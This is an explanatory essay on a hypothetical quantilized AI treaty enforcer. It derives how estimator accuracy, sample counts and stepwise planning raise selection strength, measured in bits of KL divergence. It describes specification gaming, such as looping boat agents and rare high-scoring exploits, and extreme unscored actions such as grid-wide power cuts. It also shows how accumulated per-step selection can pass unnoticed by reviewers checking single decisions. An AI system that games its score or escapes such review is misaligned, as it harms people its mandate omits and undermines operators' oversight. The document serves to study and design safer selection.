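# How accurate scoring strengthens selection in a quantilized AI enforcer

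## What is a quantilized enforcer, and why give it a strong predictor?

A quantilized enforcer is a hypothetical AI system whose only job is to prevent or stop a defined class of violations, with a built-in limit on how hard it pursues that job. It considers many possible actions, predicts how well each would work, and picks one at random from the few that score best. An AI that always takes the action with the highest predicted result may do something extreme that its designers never thought to forbid, and choosing at random among good actions makes that less likely. How strongly the system still optimizes depends partly on how many top-scoring actions its operators let it choose from and, less obviously, partly on how accurate its predictions are.

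Suppose a group of states signs a treaty against biological weapons and gives an AI system, the enforcer, the sole task of detecting and stopping banned weapons work. The enforcer can ask a company for records, send inspectors, hold a shipment at a border or call in the national police.

States might want an AI enforcer because they do not trust one another's promises. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses treaties as an example of a setting where trust is essential but hard to establish, and where a commitment helps only if the other parties believe it. According to the paper, AI agents might work as commitment devices because they can carry out actions under conditions too complex for an ordinary contract.

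Writers have already proposed AI enforcers of a kind. In *Narrow AI Nanny*, Turchin looks for the simplest and safest AI that could watch the whole world and prevent anyone from creating a dangerous superintelligence. He builds on Ben Goertzel's earlier "AI Nanny", which he thinks would be hard to control because it is itself superintelligent. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a fictional scenario from 2026, includes a treaty-enforcing AI called Consensus-1. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog took Consensus-1 to be an impartial arbiter and objected that the humans in the story would not really stay in charge of it. None of these proposals seems to specify a quantilizer, so an account of a quantilized enforcer has to draw on general results about quantilizers, selection by imperfect scores, and language models that choose among their own drafts.

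### Why not simply take the best action?

Maximizing causes trouble because a mandate never lists everything its writers care about. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, collects some well-known cases from machine learning in which systems did very well on the quantity their designers had written down without doing what the designers wanted. An agent that learned to play the boat-racing game Coastrunners drove in a small circle, hitting the same boost again and again, and never finished the race. Simulated creatures that were supposed to evolve to walk reached high speeds by growing large legs and falling over.

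The enforcer's written objective measures how much banned weapons work it stops. Cutting power to every industrial district that contains a fermenter would score well, and so might taking control of communications at every laboratory in the signatory states. A careful official would hardly consider either action. But a search over all possible actions for the highest score would not exclude them, and the harder it searches, the more likely it is to find them.

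Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer as a remedy in a paper that MIRI announced in 2015 and that appeared at an AAAI conference workshop in 2016. The abstract, reprinted in MIRI's *New paper*, gives an example similar to the power cut, in which an AI tries to win money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which is a trusted source of candidate actions, such as a set of actions weighted by how likely a human is to perform them. It ranks these actions by expected result and selects one at random from the top fraction. The enforcer's base distribution might be a model that imitates experienced, careful inspectors and treaty officials.

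Carey gives the definition in symbols. Let $D(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ under the base distribution, and let $q$, the quantile, be the fraction from which the system may choose. A q-quantilizer then selects each action above the cut-off with probability

$$Q_q(a) = \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

and never selects an action below it. (An action that sits exactly on the cut-off gets whatever probability is left over.) With $q = 1$ the system just imitates the officials. As $q$ shrinks towards zero it approaches a maximizer, although one that can only choose among things the officials might conceivably do. In between, no action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the base distribution, and Taylor's guarantee about expected costs rests on that ceiling.

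*Embedded Agency* (2019) uses an analogy to explain why this should be safer. If a large heap of apples contains one rotten apple, a person who picks at random will very probably get a good one, even without inspecting any. Someone who optimizes as hard as possible for some feature of apples may end up choosing among only the bad ones.

Experiments give the idea partial support. Carey tested quantilizers in three simple simulated tasks (a car between two hills, a hopping robot and a pinball game), each with a reward that differed from what the designer wanted. In all three, a system that maximized the given reward did badly on the real goal, and the quantilizers beat it. Compared with a system that imitated people, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ did much better on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two. So these small tasks seem to support quantilizing over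 maximizing more strongly than quantilizing over imitation.

### One decision, step by step

Suppose the enforcer uses a 1% quantile and learns that a small food company has bought far more growth medium than its declared business could use.

The enforcer first draws, say, 1,000 candidate actions from the base distribution. Most are what an official would do on an ordinary day, such as writing to the company or asking the supplier for invoices. Some are bolder, like an unannounced inspection that same night, and a handful are odd.

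Next, an outcome estimator scores each candidate by predicting how well the action will serve the mandate. The outcome is how well the action actually serves it. The enforcer can act only on scores because outcomes lie in the future, and 999 of the 1,000 never happen because those candidates are discarded.

It then ranks the candidates by score, keeps the top ten, and draws one of the ten by lot. That one it carries out.

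This is already an approximation. The definition refers to the top 1% of the whole base distribution, but when the base is something like a language model, nobody can list and sort every possible output, so we use samples instead. *BOND* (2024), a paper on training language models, estimates where an answer ranks by drawing other answers from the same model and calculating the share that score no higher. In that paper, the method worked well even with few samples.

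The enforcer's cut-off approximates the true top 1%. If it draws 1,000 candidates independently and keeps ten, the cut-off will typically fall between the true top 0.7% and 1.3%. With 10,000 candidates and 100 kept, the range narrows to roughly 0.9% to 1.1%. The extra candidates make the cut-off more exact but no stricter, because the enforcer still keeps the same fraction.

With only 100 candidates, the top 1% is a single action, so there is no random choice left to make. The procedure is then best-of-n, which draws n candidates from the base distribution and takes the one with the highest score. Developers already use best-of-n with language models, and much of the evidence about selection by scores comes from there. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, best-of-n filters the underlying model's outputs without changing the model.

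Best-of-100 is similar to a 1% quantilizer but not identical. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) models best-of-n as drawing n random numbers between 0 and 1, each standing for a candidate's rank in the base distribution, and keeping the largest. Under this model, the chance that none of 100 candidates is in the true top 1% is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. So in more than a third of its decisions, best-of-100 takes an action that an exact 1% quantilizer would never take.

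Best-of-n and a quantilizer differ more as the number of candidates grows. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains that best-of-n returns only actions drawn from the base distribution, so its chance of finding a rare exploit (an action that earns a high score in a way nobody intended) depends on how common the exploit is in the base and on the number of draws. Suppose one official action in 10,000 is such an exploit and it outscores everything else. Best-of-100 will select it about 1% of the time, and best-of-10,000 about 63% of the time. A 1% quantilizer that draws 10,000 candidates will also draw the exploit about 63% of the time, but it then picks at random from the top 100, so its overall chance of selecting the exploit is only 1%.

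All of this assumes a trustworthy base distribution. *Embedded Agency* reasonably asks where such a distribution would come from, since a model that imitates officials may imitate bad ones or generalize strangely to cases no official has met. Building the selector may also be difficult. In a comment thread at Forethought, a research organisation, someone who co-wrote a post about risk-averse AIs called training a quantilizer an open problem. Carey did train some by having a network imitate only the top-scoring human demonstrations, but he warns that such a network only approximates the quantilizer in the theorems, and that it learns from a sample of the base distribution rather than the distribution itself. The enforcer described here avoids the approximation in the trained network by selecting afresh at each decision, which requires many predictions per action.

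### Opponents who adapt

Unlike a pinball player, the enforcer works against people who will change their behaviour in response to it, which is an additional reason to give it good predictions.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that, against well-resourced and mostly covert adversaries like these, verification and enforcement should aim to make violations several orders of magnitude harder, for example by making a prohibited training run take more than a hundred times as long. The paper is about treaties on AI rather than germs, and it doesn't cover enforcement itself.

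Suppose the estimator has learned from past cases that holding large shipments of growth medium works well. Violators notice and start buying in small lots through a dozen shell companies. The holds stop catching anyone, but the estimator still scores them highly. The enforcer's ranking is now out of date, so picking from its top 1% achieves little.

Its operators have two obvious responses. They can lower the quantile, so that the enforcer keeps only the top 0.1%. *Embedded Agency* warns against this kind of adjustment, because performance seems to improve as the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly without warning. Or they can leave the quantile alone and build a better estimator, with fresher data and a larger model. This looks more prudent, because it makes the enforcer better informed without changing anything people think of as a safety setting. Operators under pressure from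 clever violators would probably choose it repeatedly.

### Two errors, of which prediction cures one

Whether better prediction really is the prudent choice depends on what can go wrong with a high-scoring action, and two quite different things can.

The score may be wrong about the outcome, which is called prediction error. For example, the estimator might give a border hold an 80% chance of stopping the suspected work, even though the material crossed the border last week and the real chance is close to zero.

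The mandate may also leave something out. Suppose the estimator correctly gives a district-wide power cut a 95% chance of stopping the weapons work. The cut kills the laboratory's cultures, but it also kills patients in a hospital on the same grid. The mandate covers only weapons work, so these deaths don't affect the score. Unscored harm is damage an action causes that neither the mandate nor the score takes into account.

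Carey's framework has a place for the second error. He splits a system's true performance into an explicit reward, which the designer has managed to write down, and an implicit reward, which the designer cares about but has left unstated. For the enforcer, the explicit part corresponds to the outcome and the implicit part, when it is negative, to unscored harm. Carey's systems receive the explicit reward of each demonstration as a known number, however, whereas the enforcer has to forecast it. That adds the first error, and the two relations are

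$$\text{score} = \text{outcome} + \text{prediction error}$$

$$\text{overall value} = \text{outcome} - \text{unscored harm}$$

A better estimator shrinks the prediction error in the first line but doesn't change the second line, because unscored harm is not part of what it predicts. A very capable estimator could perhaps also predict the deaths in the hospital if someone used it for that, but the forecast would not change the ranking unless someone also rewrote the mandate to count such deaths.

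Theoretical work on quantilizers often doesn't need this distinction. In *Another view of quantilizers*, for instance, the score estimates an unknown true objective with a small average error across the base distribution, and the quantilizer is the cautious choice for someone who fears that the remaining errors fall in the worst possible places. A bad forecast and a forgotten hospital both count as gaps between estimate and objective. Treating them alike is reasonable when the estimator stays fixed, but improving its forecasts reduces the first kind of error without correcting the second.

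### The same quantile, a stronger optimizer

Suppose that exactly ten of the enforcer's 1,000 candidate actions for dealing with the food company would find and close a hidden laboratory. If the estimator has no predictive power, the ten actions it ranks highest are arbitrary, and the lottery among them picks a successful action 1% of the time, the same rate as the officials whom the base distribution imitates. If the estimator is perfect, it ranks the ten successful actions highest, and the lottery always picks one of them.

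According to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), a reward model (the counterpart of the outcome estimator) that ranks all outputs correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, for any number of draws. "Optimal" refers to the true reward, which for the enforcer is the outcome, so the result gives no assurance about unscored harm. The paper also shows that the result fails when developers use the reward model to train a language model, where a perfectly accurate reward model can do worse than a less accurate one.

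Both versions of the enforcer drew from the same base distribution, kept the top 1%, and picked at random from the ten options that remained. The first behaved like an average official, while the second chose only from the best 1% of official decisions. If "strength of optimization" means how far the enforcer pushes the world towards its mandate, it rose from zero to the maximum a 1% quantile allows, even though nobody changed a setting for optimization strength.

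## How many bits of selection do the quantile and the sample count apply?

The enforcer with the useless estimator and the enforcer with the perfect one both kept ten candidates out of 1,000, so they departed from the officials' habits by the same amount. Researchers measure that departure in bits. The estimator's accuracy doesn't change the number of bits, but it does affect how much the selection changes the outcome.

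An enforcer applies one bit of selection when it discards the lower-scoring half of its candidates and picks at random from the rest. Each further halving adds one bit, so three bits leave one candidate in eight. Keeping the top 1% takes between six and seven bits, since six halvings leave 1.56% and seven leave 0.78%.

Some selection rules don't cut the candidates into kept and discarded so cleanly, and for those we need KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). For each action, divide the probability that the enforcer selects it, $S(a)$, by its probability under the base distribution, $D(a)$, and take the base-2 logarithm of the ratio. Then average these logarithms, weighting each action by how often the enforcer selects it:

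$$D_{KL}(S \,\|\, D) = \sum_a S(a)\,\log_2\frac{S(a)}{D(a)}$$

Suppose officials send a letter 50% of the time, inspect 30% of the time and hold a shipment 20% of the time, while the enforcer takes these actions 20%, 40% and 40% of the time. The enforcer is then 1.33 times as likely as the officials to inspect, twice as likely to hold a shipment and less than half as likely to send a letter. The average of the base-2 logarithms of these three ratios, weighted by how often the enforcer takes each action, is about 0.30 bits. If the enforcer copied the officials exactly, every ratio would be 1 and the average would be zero.

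OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a post on what happens when developers optimize a stand-in for what they want, uses KL divergence to measure "how much optimization we have done". KL divergence is easy to calculate, though whether it measures optimization well is a question for later.

### The quantilizer

Every action that a q-quantilizer can select has become exactly $1/q$ times as likely as before (leaving aside any action that sits on the cut-off). All the ratios in the average are therefore equal, and

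$$D_{KL} = \log_2\frac{1}{q}$$

A 1% quantilizer applies $\log_2 100 = 6.64$ bits.

The same formula applies to "rewind-and-repeat", a procedure that Ahmad Beirami and colleagues analyse in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*. It draws candidates one at a time, without ranking them, and takes the first whose score reaches a fixed threshold. If a share $w$ of the base distribution reaches the threshold, the procedure takes $1/w$ draws on average and its divergence is the logarithm of $1/w$. If an enforcer knew the exact score at which its top 1% begins, it could use this procedure to act as an exact 1% quantilizer, with about 100 draws per decision.

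Beirami and colleagues also show how to estimate the divergence when $w$ is unknown. If the first success comes on draw $M$, the estimate is $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots + 1/(M-1)$. This sum varies a lot from one decision to the next, but its average is exactly $\ln(1/w)$. With only a log of how many candidates the enforcer drew for each decision, an auditor could roughly estimate how strongly it had been selecting.

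### Best-of-n

Best-of-n takes slightly more work, because it has no sharp cut-off. If candidates' ranks are again treated as random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, all $n$ of them fall below $u$ with probability $u^n$, so the highest rank has density $nu^{n-1}$, as *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (2026) derives in a few lines. That density is also the ratio we need, since the density before selection was 1 everywhere. Averaging its natural logarithm gives

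$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\,\ln\!\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The constant factor $n$ contributes $\ln n$, and $(n-1)\ln u$ contributes the subtracted term, because $\ln u$ averages $-1/n$ under this density. Natural logarithms give the answer in nats, and one nat is 1.44 bits.

| Selection rule | Bits of selection | Largest factor by which an action can become likelier |
|---|---|---|
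| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 3.32 | 10 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 6.64 | 100 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.001 | 9.97 | 1,000 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.02 | 10 |
| Best-of-100 | 5.22 | 100 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 8.52 | 1,000 |
| Best-of-1,000,000 | 18.49 | 1,000,000 |

For large $n$, best-of-n applies about 1.44 fewer bits of selection than a quantilizer with $q = 1/n$, because it often draws no sample from the top $1/n$. Best-of-100 applies about as many bits as a 2.7% quantilizer.

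Best-of-100 and the 2.7% quantilizer apply equal bits of selection but behave differently. The best-of-100 pick outscores a random official action about 99.0% of the time, against 98.7% for the quantilizer. This fits the examples that Beirami and colleagues plot, in which best-of-n wins more often than a fixed threshold does at the same divergence. But best-of-100 can make a single action 100 times as likely, while the quantilizer can make it at most 37 times as likely. Someone who fears one terrible action more than a slightly lower average would probably prefer the quantilizer.

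Each additional bit also requires about twice as many candidates, so going from a thousand candidates to a million adds only ten bits. OpenAI treats this as the main limitation of best-of-n. In settings such as summarization, its researchers could typically reach about 10 nats (14.4 bits) with reinforcement learning before the true objective began to fall, and best-of-n would need around 60,000 samples to reach 10 nats.

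### Why the best-of-n figure is only an upper bound

For several years, papers on language models gave $\ln n - (n-1)/n$ as the divergence of best-of-n. OpenAI added the condition that the distribution has no point masses, meaning that no single output has a probability above zero. Real outputs do, and Beirami and colleagues (ICML 2025) prove that in this case the expression is an upper bound on the divergence.

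We can picture the base distribution as a line of length 1. Each action occupies a stretch as long as its base probability, and the actions are ordered by score from lowest on the left to highest on the right. Drawing an action means picking a random point on the line, and best-of-$n$ keeps the rightmost of $n$ points.

That rightmost point leans to the right even within the stretch where it lands. The formula counts this lean as selection. But every point in a stretch stands for the same action, so the lean makes no difference to what the enforcer does. For a stretch running from $a$ to $b$, the proof separates the two quantities:

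$$(b^n - a^n)\ln\frac{b^n - a^n}{b-a} = \int_a^b nu^{n-1}\ln\!\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du \;-\; g_n(a,b)$$

The left side is the action's true contribution to the divergence. The integral is its contribution according to the formula, and $g_n(a,b)$ is the excess due to the lean. This excess is a probability times the KL divergence of the leaning point from an evenly spread one, so it can't be negative. Summing over all the stretches gives the true divergence on the left, and $\ln n - (n-1)/n$ minus the total excess on the right.

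The bound is close to the true divergence when every action is rare. If no action has a base probability above $\delta$, the bound exceeds the true divergence by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$ nats, which is 0.002 nats for best-of-1,000 when $\delta$ is one in a billion. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) argues less formally that the two are nearly equal for a language model because it has so many possible responses, each of them very improbable.

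The formula's error is no longer tiny when the best action is common enough to appear repeatedly among the samples. With $L$ equally likely actions, the true divergence levels off at $\log_2 L$ bits once $n$ reaches roughly $L$, while the formula's value keeps rising. Beirami and colleagues observed this with Google's nine-billion-parameter language model Gemma 2. On the prompt "What is the capital of France?", where answers vary little, the formula was already well above the true divergence at around 20 samples.

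One of their constructed cases resembles the rare exploit discussed earlier. It has five possible outputs. The highest-scoring one has a probability of one in 10,000, and the other four share the rest equally. As $n$ grows, the divergence soon flattens out at about 2 bits, because best-of-n nearly always returns the best of the four common outputs. Once $n$ approaches 10,000, the rare output starts to appear among the draws and the divergence climbs towards 13.3 bits. An operator who saw the divergence level off at a few hundred samples might reasonably, but in this case wrongly, conclude that further sampling was harmless.

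### Coarse scores apply less selection

Beirami and colleagues assume that no two actions have the same score. Many real scores produce ties, which lower the divergence for much the same reason as repeated outputs do. If the enforcer breaks ties at random, a group of tied actions behaves like a single action with their combined probability.

Suppose the estimator gives only a pass or a fail, and 20% of official actions pass. *BOND* contains an exact expression for best-of-n with ties. For an action $a$,

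$$S(a) = D(a)\; p_{\le}^{\,n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{p_<}{p_{\le}}\right)^{i-1}$$

where $p_<$ is the share of the base distribution that scores strictly lower than the action and $p_{\le}$ is the share that scores no higher. For a passing action these are 0.8 and 1, so its probability grows by a factor of $1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + \dots$, with one term for each sample. However many terms there are, the sum never exceeds 5. Best-of-n on this score therefore can't apply more than $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits, whatever $n$ is.

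With ten samples, the quantilized enforcer applies 1.62 bits of selection, while the standard formula gives 2.02. With 100 samples, it is very close to its limit of 2.32 bits, while the formula gives 5.22. With a million samples, it still applies about 2.32 bits, and the formula overestimates the selection by about 16 bits.

The effect of a coarse score on a quantilizer depends on how ties are broken. A 1% quantilizer with this estimator finds 20% of its candidates tied at the top and has to take its 1% from among them. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) defines the quantilizer so that tied actions at the cut-off share the available probability in proportion to their base probabilities. Every passing action then becomes five times as likely, and the 1% quantilizer applies only 2.32 bits. Carey, following Taylor, allows the designer to order tied actions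 arbitrarily. The enforcer might then break ties alphabetically and always choose from the same small slice of passing actions. This applies the full 6.64 bits, but 4.32 of them come from alphabetical order, which is unrelated to how well the actions would work.

Suppose the operators replace the pass/fail estimator with one that outputs a probability of success to several decimal places, which eliminates the ties. With $n$ and $q$ unchanged, best-of-1,000 goes from 2.32 bits to as many as 8.52, and the 1% quantilizer with proportional tie-breaking goes from 2.32 to 6.64. So a more detailed score can strengthen selection whether or not the extra detail is accurate.

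### Picking at random from the top k of n

In the food-company case the enforcer chose by lot among the best $k = 10$ of $n = 1000$ candidates.

There is a simple limit on how much this can favour any particular action. An action with base probability $D(a)$ appears on average $nD(a)$ times among the $n$ candidates. Each appearance wins the lottery with probability $1/k$ if it makes the top $k$, and zero otherwise. So

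$$S(a) \le \frac{n}{k}\,D(a)$$

No action becomes more than $n/k$ times as likely as before, so the divergence can't exceed $\log_2(n/k)$. Both bounds hold regardless of ties or the number of distinct actions. With $k = 1$, the bound on the divergence is the ceiling for best-of-n.

If the enforcer keeps a fixed fraction, so that $k/n = q$, the limit is $\log_2(1/q)$ at every sample count. Drawing more candidates only brings the total up towards it. When the scores have no ties and every action is rare, one can calculate the total numerically:

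| Candidates drawn | Candidates kept | Bits of selection |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 6.2 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 6.5 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 6.6 |
| No limit | 1% | 6.64 |

The shortfall at small sample counts comes from variation in the cut-off, which hardly lowers the average quality of the picks. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) compares an ideal policy that selects from the exact top $1/M$ of the base distribution with a version built from $N$ samples. The ideal policy's pick outscores a random draw from the base with probability $1 - 1/(2M)$, and the sampled version loses at most $1/(N+1)$ of that probability. For the top 1% and 1,000 samples, the probability is 99.5% for the ideal policy and at least 99.4% for the sampled version.

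Extra samples add selection pressure without limit only if the number of candidates the enforcer keeps, $k$, stays fixed while the number it samples, $n$, grows. Best-of-n is the extreme example. (Even then, the supply of distinct actions and distinct scores sets a cap.) Suppose the enforcer's software contains the instruction "keep the best ten", written when the computing budget allowed only 1,000 candidates. Years later, computing is cheaper and an engineer raises the number of candidates to a million. The enforcer still chooses at random from ten candidates, using the same code, but it has become roughly a 0.001% quantilizer, and its selection has risen from 6.2 bits to about 16.2. An enforcer that defines its shortlist as a percentage avoids this problem.

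### Plans with many steps

An investigation is more likely to be a series of choices than the single choice considered so far, and selection accumulates over the series.

Suppose the enforcer deals with the food company in twenty steps over a month. At each step it draws candidates for that step alone, scores them, and picks at random from the better half, so $q = 0.5$. Each choice applies only one bit of selection, but the probability of a whole plan is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given the steps before it. Every step doubles the ratio of the enforcer's probability to the officials', so the completed plan is $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, times as likely as under the base distribution. That is 20 bits, about twice as many as a single choice at $q = 0.001$ applies.

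If the scores tend to favour forceful steps, each step the enforcer takes will be one that officials might well have taken, since they act in the more forceful half of their range half the time. Someone reviewing the enforcer's decisions one at a time would therefore find nothing unusual, even though officials would act that forcefully twenty times in a row in only about one investigation in a million.

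Selection from best-of-n accumulates in the same way. Beirami and colleagues show that when a language model generates its answer in blocks and applies best-of-n to each block, the total divergence is at most the expected number of blocks times $\ln n - (n-1)/n$ nats. With ten candidates at each of twenty steps, the total is at most 40.5 bits. If the enforcer instead used those 200 candidate steps to write ten complete plans and chose the best plan, it would apply at most 2.02 bits.

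*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) explains this difference using a simplified model in which the steps are independent and a plan's reward is the average reward of its steps. Long plans have similar rewards in this model because good and bad steps average out. Finding a complete plan that is much better than average therefore takes a number of samples that grows exponentially with the plan's length. With selection at each step, the number of samples needed per step doesn't depend on the plan's length.

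For example, suppose each step is good with probability one half. Drawing five candidates per step and keeping a good one whenever there is one yields an average of about 19.4 good steps out of 20, using 100 draws. Only about one in 50,000 complete plans drawn at random has 19 or more good steps, so an enforcer that scored whole plans would need to write about 50,000 of them to expect one that good. According to the paper, a real language model fits neither assumption, and the difference between the two methods comes from sampling. With exact knowledge of the distribution and the rewards, selecting by step and selecting by plan could reach the same reward at the same divergence. When the enforcer can only sample, the number of complete plans it can write limits how hard it can select among them, and selecting step by step removes most of that limit.

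Operators can hold a twenty-step plan to the 6.64 bits of a single 1% choice in two ways. They can loosen every step, letting the enforcer pick from the top 79% each time ($0.79^{20}$ is about 0.01), or they can score whole plans and apply the 1% quantile once. In the second case the candidates would have to be policies, meaning rules for what to do in each situation that might arise, because the company will react to the first few steps and a fixed list of twenty would be a poor plan. Carey treats his multi-step games this way, with the agent's entire policy as the action and the reward of a whole episode as its score. With policies as the candidates, the $1/q$ ceiling applies to the investigation as a whole, but the estimator has to predict how a month of moves and countermoves will end, which is much harder than predicting the result of one letter.

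## How much of the selection reaches the outcome when the predictor is accurate?

An estimator that forecasts a month of moves and countermoves will probably be less accurate than one that forecasts the reply to a single letter. With the less accurate estimator, the same number of bits of selection has less effect on the outcome. In the simplest statistical model, this effect is proportional to accuracy, so doubling the estimator's accuracy doubles the effect of using the same quantile.

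### From score to outcome

Take all the actions that officials might choose in a case, and measure the score and the outcome of each in standard deviations from the average. Accuracy, written ρ, is the correlation between the two. Suppose that score and outcome are jointly normal, which means that each follows a bell curve and that a straight line plus random scatter connects them. Then

$$\text{outcome} = \rho \times \text{score} + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\times \text{noise}$$

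The noise stands for everything about the outcome that the estimator does not predict. It follows a standard normal distribution and is independent of the score. The square root keeps the outcome's standard deviation at 1.

The enforcer selects on the score alone, so it can't favour candidates whose noise happens to be good. Among the actions it selects, the noise still averages zero, which leaves

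$$\text{mean outcome shift} = \rho \times i$$

where $i$, the selection intensity, is how far above average the selected candidates score, in standard deviations.

For a quantilizer, $i$ is the average of a bell curve above a cut-off $z$. The curve's height at $s$ is $\varphi(s) = e^{-s^2/2}/\sqrt{2\pi}$, and its slope is $-s\,\varphi(s)$, so the integral is easy:

$$i = \frac{1}{q}\int_z^\infty s\,\varphi(s)\,ds = \frac{\varphi(z)}{q}$$

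With $q = 0.01$, the cut-off lies 2.33 standard deviations above the average, where the curve's height is 0.0267, so $i = 2.67$. The enforcer that keeps ten candidates out of 1,000 has an intensity of about 2.65, so sampling reduces it only slightly. For best-of-n, $i$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a bell curve. It has no simple formula, but numerical integration gives 1.54 for ten draws and 2.51 for a hundred.

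Multiplying by ρ gives the outcome shift, in standard deviations:

| Selection rule | i | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 1.76 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 1.58 | 1.74 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 2.67 | 0.80 | 1.33 | 2.40 | 2.64 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.001 | 3.37 | 1.01 | 1.68 | 3.03 | 3.33 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 1.62 | 2.92 | 3.21 |
| Best-of-1,000,000 | 4.86 | 1.46 | 2.43 | 4.38 | 4.81 |

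Suppose officials' actions delay a suspected weapons project by six months on average, with a standard deviation of two months. A 1% quantilizer with ρ = 0.3 achieves an average delay of 7.6 months. Raising ρ to 0.9 increases the average delay to 10.8 months.

Accuracy also makes the outcomes more consistent. When ρ = 0.5, the standard deviation of the outcome among actions selected at $q = 0.01$ is about 0.88, only slightly less than among ordinary official actions, and about one selected action in fifteen has a worse outcome than the officials' average. At ρ = 0.99, the standard deviation falls to about 0.34, and almost no selected actions fall below that average.

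The formula $\rho \times i$ holds whenever the average outcome rises in a straight line with the score, even without the full bell-curve assumption, but the values of $i$ in the table do assume bell-shaped scores. Errors that grow among the highest-scoring candidates would make the relationship nonlinear, and outcomes with rare but enormous values would make the standard deviation a poor unit.

### Breeders and recruiters use the same formula

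Animal breeders have long relied on this calculation. In truncation selection, a breeder ranks animals on some trait and lets only the top fraction reproduce, which is what a quantilizer does to actions. The breeder's equation predicts the result:

$$R = h^2 S$$

$S$ is how far the chosen parents exceed the herd's average, and $R$ is how far their offspring exceed it. Heritability, $h^2$, is the share of the trait's variation that comes from inherited differences.

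Suppose weight in a flock of sheep has a standard deviation of 8 kg and a heritability of 0.25. The heaviest 10% average 1.76 standard deviations, or 14 kg, above the flock. Their lambs will grow to be about 3.5 kg heavier than the flock's average, because a quarter of the parents' advantage is inherited.

In the enforcer's terms, the weight on the scale is the score and the animal's inherited value is the outcome. The correlation between them is $h$, the square root of heritability, and here $h = 0.5$. Inherited value has a standard deviation of 4 kg, so multiplying $\rho \times i$ by that gives $0.5 \times 1.76 \times 4 = 3.5$ kg again. A breeder who judges inherited value more accurately, for example by also looking at each animal's relatives, gets a larger response while still selecting 10% of the animals.

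Recruiters face a similar problem with aptitude tests. A test's validity is the correlation between its scores and later job performance, and the selection ratio is the share of applicants hired. If recruiters hire nearly everyone, even an excellent test helps very little, just as an accurate estimator helps very little in an enforcer whose quantile is close to 1.

Unlike the breeder's equation, the tables that H. C. Taylor and J. T. Russell published in 1939 give the share of people hired who will do the job well, based on the validity, the selection ratio and the share of all applicants who would do well. If half the applicants would do well and an employer hires the top 10% on a test with a validity of 0.5, about 84% of the people hired will do well.

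In the food-company case, a 1% quantilizer closed the hidden laboratory 1% of the time with a useless estimator and every time with a perfect one. The same calculation gives success rates for estimators in between. If score and outcome are jointly normal and the successful actions are those with the best 1% of outcomes, the quantilizer succeeds about 13% of the time at a correlation of ρ = 0.5, 38% at 0.8, 67% at 0.95 and 85% at 0.99.

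When only a very good action will work, the last gains in accuracy matter a great deal. Raising accuracy from 0.95 to 0.99 improves the average outcome by only 4%, but it raises the chance of closing the laboratory by 18 percentage points.

### Bits measured on the outcome

Two measures of effective strength are the average shift and the KL divergence between the outcomes of the actions the enforcer selects and those of ordinary official actions. The divergence is zero when the estimator is useless, because the two distributions are identical, and when the estimator is perfect it equals the full 6.64 bits that a 1% quantilizer applies to the score.

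For accuracies in between, the relevant theorem is a strong data-processing inequality. The ordinary data-processing inequality says that adding noise can't make two distributions easier to tell apart. The strong versions, which Polyanskiy and Wu (2015), in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*, survey and extend, put a number on how much closer together the noise must bring them. For a jointly normal pair the number is ρ²:

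$$\text{outcome bits} \le \rho^2 \times \text{bits of selection}$$

The proof adds the noise in tiny doses. Start with the distribution of the selected scores, and let $D(0)$ be its divergence from a standard bell curve. Each dose pulls all values slightly towards zero and adds just enough noise that a standard bell curve would stay as it was. After a time $t$, a value's correlation with its starting point is $e^{-t}$. The divergence $D(t)$ falls at a rate $J(t)$, which measures how steeply the ratio of the two densities varies. A result called the log-Sobolev inequality guarantees that $J(t)$ is at least $2D(t)$. Hence

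$$\frac{dD}{dt} \le -2D \quad\text{and so}\quad D(t) \le e^{-2t}D(0)$$

Stopping when $e^{-t} = \rho$ gives the factor ρ².

There is also a floor. Of all distributions with average $m$, the one that diverges least from a standard bell curve is the same curve moved along by $m$, and its divergence is $m^2/2$ nats. Putting in $m = \rho i$ gives a minimum for the outcome bits. For a 1% quantilizer the two limits are fairly close:

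| Accuracy (ρ) | Bits of selection | Outcome bits, at least | Outcome bits, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6.64 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 6.64 | 1.28 | 1.66 |
| 0.7 | 6.64 | 2.51 | 3.26 |
| 0.9 | 6.64 | 4.15 | 5.38 |
| 0.99 | 6.64 | 5.02 | 6.51 |

An auditor who estimated selection from the number of candidates per decision would get 6.64 bits in every row. But from the first row to the last, the effect on outcomes grows about elevenfold in bits and a little more than threefold in average shift. The ratios differ because bits depend on the square of accuracy.

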